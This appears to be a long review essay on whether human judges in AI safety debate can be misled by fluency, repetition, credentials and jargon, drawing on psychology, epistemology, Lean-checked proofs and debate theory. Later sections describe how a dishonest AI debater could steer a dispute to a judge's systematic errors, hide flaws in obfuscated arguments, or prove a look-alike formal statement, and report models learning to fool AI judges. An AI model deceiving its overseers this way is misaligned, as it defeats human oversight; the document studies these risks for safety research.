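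Väth and colleagues examined the effect of expertise in a larger sample. They planned for 1,000 participants but stopped early, and analyzed 1,624 ratings from 430 people, whose education ranged from no high school diploma to a senior post in neuroscience or a related field. Irrelevant neuroscience was less appealing to people with more expertise (p < 0.001). The published model estimates imply that the irrelevant neuroscience sentence multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 among people without a high school diploma and about 1.5 among those with a general university degree. It made little difference to people with a natural science degree, and it cut the odds by about 40% among the most senior neuroscientists.

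On the log-odds scale, those estimates range from a rise of about 1.0 to a fall of about 0.5, so sensitivity to the cue itself depends on expertise. In Schmidt and Heck's experiments, by contrast, repetition raised the log-odds of a "true" judgment by almost the same amount for known and unknown statements. The exact figures for the neuroscience sentence depend on assuming that its effect changes evenly from one level of education to the next, and the lowest level had only 37 people. Still, a reversal at the highest level would be hard to explain if the sentence influenced experts as much as everyone else and they simply had more knowledge to outweigh it.

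Experts may resist irrelevant neuroscience without being better judges of explanations. In the same data, participants overall rated good explanations only slightly higher than bad ones (0.89 against 0.20 on a scale from -3 to 3), and the gap did not grow significantly with expertise. Some neuroscientists gave high marks to "explanations" that only repeated the finding. Experts may have resisted the neuroscience because they disliked seeing it used as decoration, or because they had read about the effect, which is well known in their field. Some experts do judge explanations better, since those in a study that Väth and colleagues cite separated good from bad much more sharply (1.53 against -0.66).

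Protection also seems to be limited to a person's own field. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy. Scientists still found irrelevant information appealing when they judged explanations from other fields. A panel of physicists would therefore offer limited protection against this cue in a debate about biochemistry.

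It is less certain how much the cue affects a verdict. A meta-analysis cited by Väth and colleagues combined 60 experiments and put the overall effect among laypeople at g = 0.25. With outliers removed, the effect was 0.28 when separate groups rated explanations with and without neuroscience for satisfaction, quality or felt understanding. It was 0.09 when people said how far they agreed with the material or found it convincing. In a 2014 experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah, neuroscience greatly increased how well participants thought they had understood a study (d = 0.94), but it did not make them more convinced by the study or better at spotting its flaw. Judges in a debate have to say who is right, so 0.09 is probably the better guide to how irrelevant science would affect them.

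Even the effect on satisfaction is now less certain. Hopkins and colleagues reported in 2016 that explanations are more satisfying when they include irrelevant detail from any science more basic than the one being explained, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce this in three preregistered online experiments, some with identical materials. They suggest that the effect is weaker than psychologists thought and may be changing over time. In a classroom exercise that Väth and colleagues ran with 887 students between 2008 and 2022, irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating of a good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from -2 to 2. However, the exercise used a single item, and the results varied widely from year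 to year.

### An equation from the wrong paper

Mathematics can impress even highly educated readers in the same way. For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and judged the quality of the research. One abstract had an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there.

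Participants tended to rate the abstract with the meaningless equation more highly, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. An equation is hardly easier to read than the prose around it, so this effect too seems to come from a sign of expertise. Everyone had a postgraduate degree, so lack of education cannot explain it. Familiarity with mathematics seems to have made the difference. But people choose their own fields, and those who choose the sciences might read an abstract differently even without their mathematical training.

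A reader who cannot follow an equation cannot tell whether it supports the argument or is irrelevant to it, and a debate judge may face a similar problem. Trusting the equation anyway may be sensible with published papers, where most equations are relevant, but not when a writer includes one to gain the reader's trust.

### Longer explanations

The effect of length is hard to isolate because a longer argument usually contains more evidence, which a judge should respond to. Adding a sentence about the brain also makes an explanation longer, so the neuroscience effect might have come from length alone. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two in an experiment with 322 people. Length and irrelevant neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying.

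The preference for length goes beyond neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, a 2018 paper, cites research showing that people prefer longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and even explanations that only label what they are supposed to explain. It also reviews evidence that people's sense of understanding is often unrelated to an explanation's accuracy.

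The same preference affects how people judge the output of AI systems. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's actual confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

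These experiments show that length influences people who can't easily check an answer, but they don't show that it influences them more than it influences people who can. In a debate, the opponent's reply may also reduce the appeal of a longer argument. When Liu and colleagues added jargon or length to one side of an AI debate, neither had a statistically significant effect by itself.

### Print that is hard to read

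Perceptual fluency is the ease of seeing or hearing a text, as opposed to understanding it. Reber and Schwarz reported in 1999 that people were more likely to call a statement true when its color stood out clearly against the background. Since print doesn't affect whether a claim is true, experiments of this kind should isolate fluency better than experiments on jargon. But a well-known finding about print has failed to replicate.

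An earlier experiment found that people solve tricky arithmetic puzzles better when the type is hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty makes them think more carefully. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect on how many puzzles people solved. It also found no circumstances, such as particular settings or levels of ability, in which hard-to-read type helped.

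The failure concerns careful thinking, not judgments of truth, so it does not refute what Reber and Schwarz found. But it undermines the hope that a judge could resist smooth arguments by reading them in an awkward typeface. Lessons learned from print also failed to carry over to repeated statements, and both failures are reasons to be wary of treating all kinds of ease as interchangeable. Both sides of an AI debate would normally appear in the same type, so any difference in ease between them would come from the wording, and the evidence on wording is divided.

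### Whether weaker judges rely more on surface cues

The evidence mostly supports the idea that people rely more on signs of expertise when they are less able to check a claim. Jurors gave credentials more weight when the testimony was complicated, and irrelevant neuroscience and mathematics impressed people without training in those subjects more than people with it. These studies used different cues and varied the ability to check in different ways, so they are unlikely to all share the same flaw. The main experiments on length and ease of wording did not compare people who could check with people who could not, so it is too early to extend the conclusion to all surface cues.

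Even for signs of expertise, the evidence is weaker than the evidence that repetition increases belief. Many studies support the repetition effect, while the interaction between credentials and complexity comes mainly from a trial with 54 jurors, and attempts to replicate the appeal of irrelevant science have both succeeded and failed. Researchers also compared experts with novices instead of giving relevant training to people chosen at random. Experts may be older, more skeptical or more familiar with the experiment, so the comparisons cannot establish that the ability to check is what protects them.

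However, the evidence on whether knowledge changes people's sensitivity to a cue is clearer for signs of expertise than for repetition. This may be because a reader with the right knowledge can see when a technical term or equation is irrelevant and disregard it, or even hold it against the writer. But nothing in a statement that feels familiar shows that it feels that way because the reader has seen it before and not because it is true. Expertise could then protect a judge from irrelevant jargon but not from repetition.

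An uninformed judge lacks that protection but may get some of it from the opposing debater. If one debater includes an equation that has nothing to do with the question, the other can point this out. The judge then has to decide whether the objection is sound, which may be easy if it concerns the meaning of a symbol, or impossible if it takes years of training to evaluate.

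## What makes a claim impossible for a judge to verify

A judge may be unable to verify a claim because they lack a fact, a skill or enough time, or because no human can assess the claim directly. *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2021) used the statement that Adelaide is Australia's oldest city. Many people don't know whether that is true, but anyone with a phone can find out that the oldest city is Sydney.

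A missing skill is harder to make up for. Patients looking at their own chest X-rays usually cannot tell whether a shadow is a tumor. A radiologist often can, but learning to do so takes years.

A judge may also have the skill to verify a claim but not the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organizer checking a conference schedule for conflicts. Comparing two entries is easy, but there may be hundreds of requirements for speakers and rooms. If a schedule breaks exactly one of 200 requirements, an organizer with time for 20 randomly chosen checks has a 10% chance of finding the conflict.

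Finally, some claims can't be verified by anyone. Computer programs now play the board game Go far better than the best professionals. When two such programs rate different moves as best, perhaps no human can tell from the position which is right.

The trivia experiments resemble the Adelaide case. The answers are in reference books, and participants can't check them only because the experimenters prevent it. Speckmann and Unkelbach, for instance, asked people to turn off their phones. The jurors who heard a biochemist testify and the novices who read about brain scans instead lacked the skill to assess the claims. Researchers could test repetition on claims that nobody can assess, but they could measure only whether it raised belief, not whether it led people to the wrong answer.

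### A novice between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examines what novices can do when two experts contradict each other. He assumes that the novices have no opinions on the subject firm enough to test the experts against, and that they will not become experts before they have to decide. Socrates raises a version of this problem in Plato's *Charmides*, when he wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

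Goldman divides what experts say into esoteric statements, which the novice cannot assess from personal knowledge, and exoteric statements, which the novice may be able to assess. Some esoteric statements contain words that the novice doesn't know. The novice can understand others, such as a report of what happened in a laboratory, but still cannot assess them. Even a novice who accepted all the evidence might not be able to tell how strongly it supports the conclusion.

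An argument justifies its conclusion directly when the listener has good reason to accept both the premises and the step from them to the conclusion. Novices rarely have good reason to accept both, so Goldman also considers indirect justification, in which how experts argue is a sign of how much they know. Suppose one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves several points unanswered. A novice can notice this without being able to assess any of the answers, and it gives the novice some reason to think that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

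Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may suggest that an expert had already thought through the objections. But he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that an expert's manner is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

These signs are probably even weaker in an AI debate. A language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, so few points will go unanswered, whichever side is right. Training debaters to win also rewards a persuasive manner, much as high fees reward it in expert witnesses.

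The experts' arguments are one of five sources of evidence that Goldman considers. The others are agreement from other experts, assessments of the two experts by people qualified to judge them (including academic degrees), the two experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

Agreement is worth less than it seems when experts influence one another. Suppose that an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. When experts X and Y both endorse it, the odds rise by a factor of

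[P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, false)]

If X and Y are equally reliable and reach their opinions independently, the factor is 4 × 4, or 16. If Y endorses whatever X endorses, the second fraction is 1 and the factor stays at 4. Goldman shows that it also stays at 4 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same for true and false claims. Several AI systems trained on similar data might agree because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

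Interests can be easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In an AI debate, however, both sides have the same incentive to win, and if they are two copies of one model, they also have the same credentials.

Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the best evidence of all. Novices can use it because a statement they cannot check now (an "esoteric" one) may become one they can check later (an "exoteric" one). In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. Novices who repeatedly see an astronomer's predictions come true can infer that the astronomer has some way of knowing, even if they have no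 idea what it is.

A judge can use a track record to assess even superhuman abilities. A spectator who cannot evaluate a single move in Go can still see which program wins more games. But a track record doesn't help the judge choose between two copies of the same model, and nobody can compile one for questions whose answers never become known.

### Doubts about judging the experts

Goldman called his conclusion mixed, and some later philosophers have been less hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that assessing the experts will not reliably lead a novice to a better-justified belief. If so, the novice has no good method, since assessing the issue itself is even less promising.

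Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what novices should do when every expert may be biased or have interests that differ from the novices' own, and suggests that novices are usually in this situation. A debate judge is in this situation by design, because each side argues for its answer whether or not that answer is right.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that finding the expert would help much. He cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This objection is weak where experts have a record to examine, since correct eclipse predictions count in astronomers' favor whatever their biases. It is a stronger objection to replacing lay judges with human experts.

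### From trivia to superhuman claims

The argument from fluency depends on results about trivia carrying over to claims in superhuman domains. One reason to expect this is that a judge of such claims has little or no relevant knowledge to retrieve, and participants in trivia experiments are often in nearly the same position. Participants in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiment judged about 52% of statements correctly, barely better than guessing. A judge who knows even less should depend at least as much on other cues. But this reasoning supports an effect about as large as in the trivia experiments, not a larger one, because Schmidt and Heck found that repetition influenced people about equally whether or not the answer was widely known.

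Extra motivation seems to do little to reduce the effect of repetition, so having more reason to be careful than someone filling in a quiz probably won't protect a debate judge much. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered some of their 321 participants up to 12 euros on top of a 4-euro fee, others up to 6 euros, and the rest nothing extra. In the 12-euro group, a right verdict earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents. The two groups with bonuses spent about 4.3 seconds on each statement, compared with 3.8 seconds in the group without, but they were no more accurate. Repetition raised the share of "true" verdicts from 51% to 63% overall, with a rise of 12.1 percentage points among people offered a bonus and 13.4 among the rest.

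Extra effort helps people who have something to recall or work out, and these participants had almost nothing. That makes the result more relevant to claims in superhuman domains. But a debate judge also reads reasons for and against each answer, and may learn enough from them for extra effort to help. Only experiments with real debates can show how often that happens.

Another objection is that superhuman content may be too strange to feel easy. The referential theory, which holds that repetition works by strengthening links between concepts in memory, gives this objection some support. In *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, Unkelbach and Rom (2017) use the term "references" for the concepts and associations that correspond to a statement's parts.

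In their first three experiments, both the number of references and their coherence affected how true a repeated statement seemed. In the fourth, new statements seemed truer when they shared references with statements participants had already seen. *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025) likewise reports an effect on statements that people can infer from what they have read.

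Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, point to a result from Unkelbach and Rom's third experiment that ease alone cannot explain. After reading a statement, participants judged its contradiction less true than a new statement, even though they responded to the contradiction faster. If people simply took ease as a sign of truth, they would have judged the contradiction truer.

On this theory, repetition should not change how true a statement seems if its terms correspond to nothing in the reader's memory, because there would be nothing to link. Repetition might therefore have little influence on a judge reading an argument made up of undefined symbols, and the judge might reject the argument simply because it is impossible to follow. But the judge would not be accurate, because they would be just as likely to reject a correct argument in the same symbols.

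Debaters also have good reason to avoid such language and explain their claims in familiar terms. Stump and colleagues give the example of the claim that the California condor is the world's largest bird of prey. People who know that condors are large and that California has large birds of prey may believe the claim more confidently because these facts fit together. But the facts do not establish whether the claim is true, and the Andean condor is larger. If "sparrow hawk" replaced "condor", the facts would clash because sparrow hawks are small.

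A little knowledge could therefore make a judge easier to persuade than no knowledge. An AI debater that explains a superhuman result with everyday analogies may give the judge associations that fit together without giving them a way to check the result. The advertising experiments suggest that very little knowledge is enough, since repetition raised belief even in claims about invented brands, presumably because participants knew what the products were.

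Opponents in a debate repeat each other's terms to deny each other's claims, and the theory is more reassuring about this kind of repetition. According to Ye and colleagues, Udry and Barber argue that repetition raises belief only if the meaning stays the same. If they are right, hearing a claim denied should not make it more believable, at least if the judge understands the claim well enough to notice the denial.

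Truth ratings may not measure belief. People may call a sentence true because it feels familiar at that moment, and then never rely on it again. Mikell and Powell argue that a real belief should also affect how people judge statements that follow from it or conflict with it. One of their false premises was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. They later asked about the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. If reading the premise makes people believe the Columbia statement less, familiarity cannot be the reason, because it should only raise belief.

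In the first of these experiments, with 378 people, participants who knew they were taking a true-or-false quiz still shifted their ratings in the direction the premises implied (Mikell and Powell, 2022, *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*). The shift was about a third as large as among people who were told the premises were facts. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval that began at zero, but the effect was larger and clearer in a second experiment. Repetition therefore seems to change some beliefs as well as ratings.

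This matters less for a debate than for rumors, because a judge's verdict counts when the judge gives it, even if they would change it a week later. But if beliefs spread in this way, a judge who accepts an early claim without checking it may find later steps that depend on it more convincing.

### True and false news

People can sometimes tell true claims from false ones without looking them up. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 effect sizes from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In 298 of these comparisons, participants rated true news as more accurate than news that fact-checkers had found to be false. The average difference was large (d = 1.12), about three times the average effect of repetition. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, true news averaged about 0.60 and false news about 0.36.

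Participants were also slightly more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news (d = 0.32), which counts against the idea that people accept whatever they cannot check. General skepticism offers little protection in a debate, however, because the judge has to choose between two answers, and doubting both sides equally does not help identify the right one.

The ability to tell true news from false may not carry over to AI debates either. Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis shows that people can often do this without looking anything up, but they note that false news tends to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted, so readers can often spot it without knowing the facts. A debater trained to win would learn to avoid such giveaways if they made it lose debates. Readers of news can also use what they know about politics, health and how the world works to judge how plausible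 a story is, while someone judging a claim in a superhuman domain may have no comparable background.

### Proofs that nobody has to follow

People can still verify some claims in superhuman domains, such as the factors of a very large number, and can sometimes verify a claim even when they cannot follow its supporting argument. Zhang and colleagues use the term "verifiability without transparency" for cases where a person can decide whether to accept a claim by checking it or its supporting argument, without knowing how the AI system arrived at it. The clearest examples come from mathematics and the program Lean, which checks a formal proof step by step and accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms and what has already been proved.

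In November 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. The standard method takes about n³ multiplications. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many expected the true value to be 2. A judge who relied on what sounded familiar might well have rejected the right answer.

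The paper is 111 pages long, and the formal proof is 257,771 lines. For *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself, a small independent website, rebuilt the whole proof and ran it through two separate checking programs, which both accepted it. Just reading the proof at one line per second would take about 72 hours.

The formal statement of the theorem, by contrast, is short and readable. According to Maier, it defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, and counts each operation as one unit of work. The output must equal the matrix product exactly, and the exponent is defined as the lowest growth rate that such programs can approach. The statement is that this exponent is 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic. Someone who understands this statement and runs the checker can accept the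 result without following the proof.

A Lean check is verification in the full sense because its result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how well they explained it. People still have to trust the checking program, so it helps that two separate programs agreed. Quanta Magazine reports that a Lean check also gave mathematicians confidence in the AI proof, announced in September 2026, that the equations describing fluid flow can break down. Papers without such a check are less secure. Maier notes that in October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three unformalized papers in algebraic geometry after a sign error was found.

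Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Zhang and colleagues note that a formal theorem may differ from the original claim. The matrix result has a small mismatch, because the theorem in the paper also covers programs that divide and the formal version does not. Maier explains that this hardly matters for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite fields, programs can avoid division without changing the exponent. But a reader has to notice the difference and know Strassen's result to be reassured, and most people lack the skill to do that.

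A formal statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. The matrix proof includes a result about how large certain networks must be to decide whether all the items in a list are different, and Go Check Yourself extended it to ordinary logic circuits. The claim that every circuit for this task must be large would be trivially true if the definition of a circuit accidentally excluded all those that can do it. To rule this out, Go Check Yourself constructed a working circuit for lists of every relevant size. No circuit meets the definition when there is no input, but this doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns long lists.

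A successful check also doesn't show what is important about a result. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that nobody at OpenAI noticed that the theorem about lists settled a problem open since the 1970s until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

Specialists may also come to understand a result that was out of reach when it first appeared. In early October 2026, OpenAI released its proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4. According to Maier, several human researchers had proved it in their own ways by the end of November. Shpilka (2026) had by then explained it for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In Goldman's terms, a claim that was esoteric for everyone had become exoteric for at least some people.

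A debater could deliberately create a mismatch between a formal statement and its informal description. A debater who cannot prove a claim might prove a similar-looking one and describe it in plain English as if it were the original. The judge would then have to compare the formal statement with the description, and a fluent description could make the two seem closer than they are. An opponent could make the comparison easier by pointing to the exact difference.

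Many important questions have no formal statement to check. Whether a drug is safe enough to approve depends on evidence about patients and on what counts as safe enough, and a proof checker such as Lean cannot settle either. Judges of such questions need another way to replace a claim they cannot assess with something they can, such as breaking the claim into smaller parts.

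## What debate theory asks of its human judge

In theory, a debate judge never has to assess a superhuman claim. Two debaters who disagree about such a claim must also disagree about some part of it, then about some part of that part, until they reach a step small enough for the judge to check. If this works, a judge who knows nothing about the original question can still rule correctly. The argument from fluency would then fail at its third premise, that the debate does not supply enough of what the judge lacks.

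### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the process with the choice of a vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the most damaging reply available, so the debate follows a single line of argument until one side has no answer left, and the judge doesn't weigh everything that could be said about the two places.

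Counting prime numbers, another of their examples, shows the procedure more exactly. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice splits that half the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime.

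| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

The judge checks four small sums and then whether 9 is prime. Alice loses because 9 is 3 × 3 and therefore not prime. If she had said six, all her later figures could also have been right, and Bob would have had nothing he could successfully dispute.

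Doubling the range adds only one round. For about a million numbers, the judge checks 20 sums and whether one number is prime. The correct count depends on all million numbers, but the judge looks at only one of them, because a competent opponent would have led the debate to any mistake. A novice can judge a disputed Go move for the same reason, by letting two strong programs play on from it and seeing which one wins.

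Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the judge with a computer program H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without help, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system supplies a proposed answer x, H can settle any question whose answers are easy to check, such as whether a number has a factor in a certain range. If an opponent may reply with y, Alice wins a debate about question q when

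there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", which extends the range of questions that H can settle. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

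Irving and colleagues call this result an analogy, and say that experiments are needed to show whether debate works with people. The result assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the human judge never makes a mistake. Their experiment used an image classifier as the judge. Given six randomly chosen pixels of a handwritten digit, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two programs arguing for different digits took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

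A follow-up, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, casts doubt on the explanation. Debate did only slightly better than combining the judge's answers over many random selections of pixels. The opponent seemed to help mostly by limiting how far a debater could exploit the judge's mistakes, rather than by narrowing the dispute as the theory describes.

### Three assumptions about the final step

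Debate theory applies to a human judge only if the debaters can break the claim down into steps, the judge can competently assess the last step, and the judge's errors on that step are not systematic. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists "good human input" among the conditions for debate to work.

Breaking a claim down requires a rule for combining the answers to its parts. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), all parties agree on this rule at the start, and it should be simple, such as that a claim is true if all its supporting claims are true. Counts of primes in separate ranges can be added together, but Irving and colleagues doubt that every judgment has such a rule. A doctor who weighs symptoms, scans and a patient's history may reach a sound diagnosis without being able to say how much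 each contributed.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems will probably surpass people more by learning facts about the world that people haven't learned than by doing more computation. For example, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins has learned regularities from data, and it may have no chain of small steps to show a judge. If they are right, the claims that debate handles best may not be the ones human judges most need help with.

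The last step may also be beyond the judge's competence, because it may contain words the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. It comes down to whether "the free functor from Set to Group is unique" follows from three statements that both sides accept, among them that left adjoints are unique. Someone who has never heard of functors can still see from the way the statements fit together that the conclusion follows. In Goldman's terms, the debaters have replaced an esoteric statement with an exoteric question about logic. But Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and ask whether a debater could hide a flaw in a statement that looks logical.

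People may not need to be perfect at such checks. Irving and colleagues infer from the theory that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. They do not know whether people are above that threshold. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal experimented with AI judges on code and logic in *When does debate help a weak judge*. They found that debate improved on the baselines when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

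### Flaws that neither side can find

The original theory gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them with an obfuscated argument, which both sides may know is wrong even though neither can find the mistake. In 2020, Barnes reported this problem in experiments with human debaters.

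*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. A quick test tells Bob that she is wrong, but it does not reveal the factors. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to identify which, he would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of that task.

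If one claim in ten is false at each of six levels, Bob will reach the flaw by guessing in only about one debate in a million. In the others, the debate ends at a true claim, the judge correctly says it is true, and Alice wins. The verdict is wrong even though the judge has made no mistake and has not been swayed by style.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a part to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to his error. They repeat this until the last round, when Bob's probability is compared with the human's judgment.

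Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice will probably choose a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it is only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw among ten claims again in the next round, he only has to be off by one point. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

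But an honest prover may also have an argument with ten essential steps that are all true. Bob can again give each step a 90% chance of being true, say that one of them is probably false, and receive the same small penalty. The protocol cannot distinguish these two cases, so an honest prover needs an argument that still holds when each step is slightly doubtful.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. The ten-step argument has a ρ of 10. If exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, every step has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion never follows.

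An argument from many studies can be more stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. Mathematical proofs are at the other extreme, because every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for proofs and reserving debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

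The honest prover must also know the right answer to every question the breakdown produces. If these conditions hold, an honest prover can win against any estimator. If they fail, an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover, without much more computing power than the prover. The protocol then rejects some true claims but does not reward false ones. An earlier version of this theorem was wrong because of its definition of stability, and three of the researchers corrected it.

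The guarantee has practical limits. The bound on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of parts in each breakdown, which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. More importantly for the argument from fluency, the proof treats the human's answer in the last round as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention systematic errors in human input as a problem for future protocols. Their work reduces what the honest debater has to do, but the judge still has to answer correctly in the last round.

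### Noise and systematic error

Irving, writing for UK AISI in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), represents the judge as a function

H: X → ΔY

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. The judge does not have one fixed answer to a question but gives each possible answer with a certain probability. Asking the question once draws one answer from that distribution.

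Suppose a judge answers one yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. If the people running the debate ask each question 25 times and take the majority answer, and the answers are independent, they will be right about 98% of the time on the first question and about 2% on the second. Repetition removes the error on the first question because it is random, but makes the systematic error on the second almost certain. To avoid a systematic error, they have to ask the judge a different question.

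In the counting game, a judge could mistake 91 for a prime. It looks prime because few people learn a multiplication table that includes 7 × 13. There are 25 primes up to 100. If Alice says there are 26, she can give correct figures for every range except those that contain 91. Bob can always find the false figure, but the dispute then ends at 91, and a judge who is sure that 91 is prime rules for Alice. Bob would win if the rules let him go one step further and show the judge that 7 × 13 = 91, but whoever wrote the rules would have had to foresee that judges make this mistake.

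Prior beliefs can cause the same problem. Irving and colleagues point to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by whether it is valid. If Alice opens with a falsehood that most people believe, Bob may have to rely on premises that both debaters know are true but the judge rejects.

### How a debater can choose the judge's mistake

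A judge who is nearly always right may still be easy to beat, because a dishonest debater can try to end the debate at a question the judge gets wrong. If Alice lies in the counting game, she decides which range contains the false figure. If Alice is honest and Bob lies, he chooses which of her true figures to dispute.

Suppose a judge gets 1% of possible final steps wrong because of how they are worded, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 300 such steps. If the errors are independent, the probability that the judge gets all 300 right is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. The debater therefore has about a 95% chance of having at least one winning step. The table gives this chance for other values.

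| Share of steps misjudged | 30 steps to choose from | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

A test on randomly chosen steps would show that this judge is 99% accurate but would not reveal the danger, because a debater trained to win does not choose steps at random.

The calculation is pessimistic in some ways. The debater has to know or learn which steps the judge gets wrong, and build a consistent false argument that ends at one of them. The opponent may reword the step or break it down further. The judge's errors may also be correlated. If all 300 steps concern similar things, the judge may be reliable on every one of them or wrong about many.

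Debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses during training because they are rewarded for every win. AI judges already have this problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that models trained against an AI judge learn to fool it into giving undeserved rewards. Adding a debate opponent reduces this, which suggests that opponents prevent some ways of deceiving the judge.

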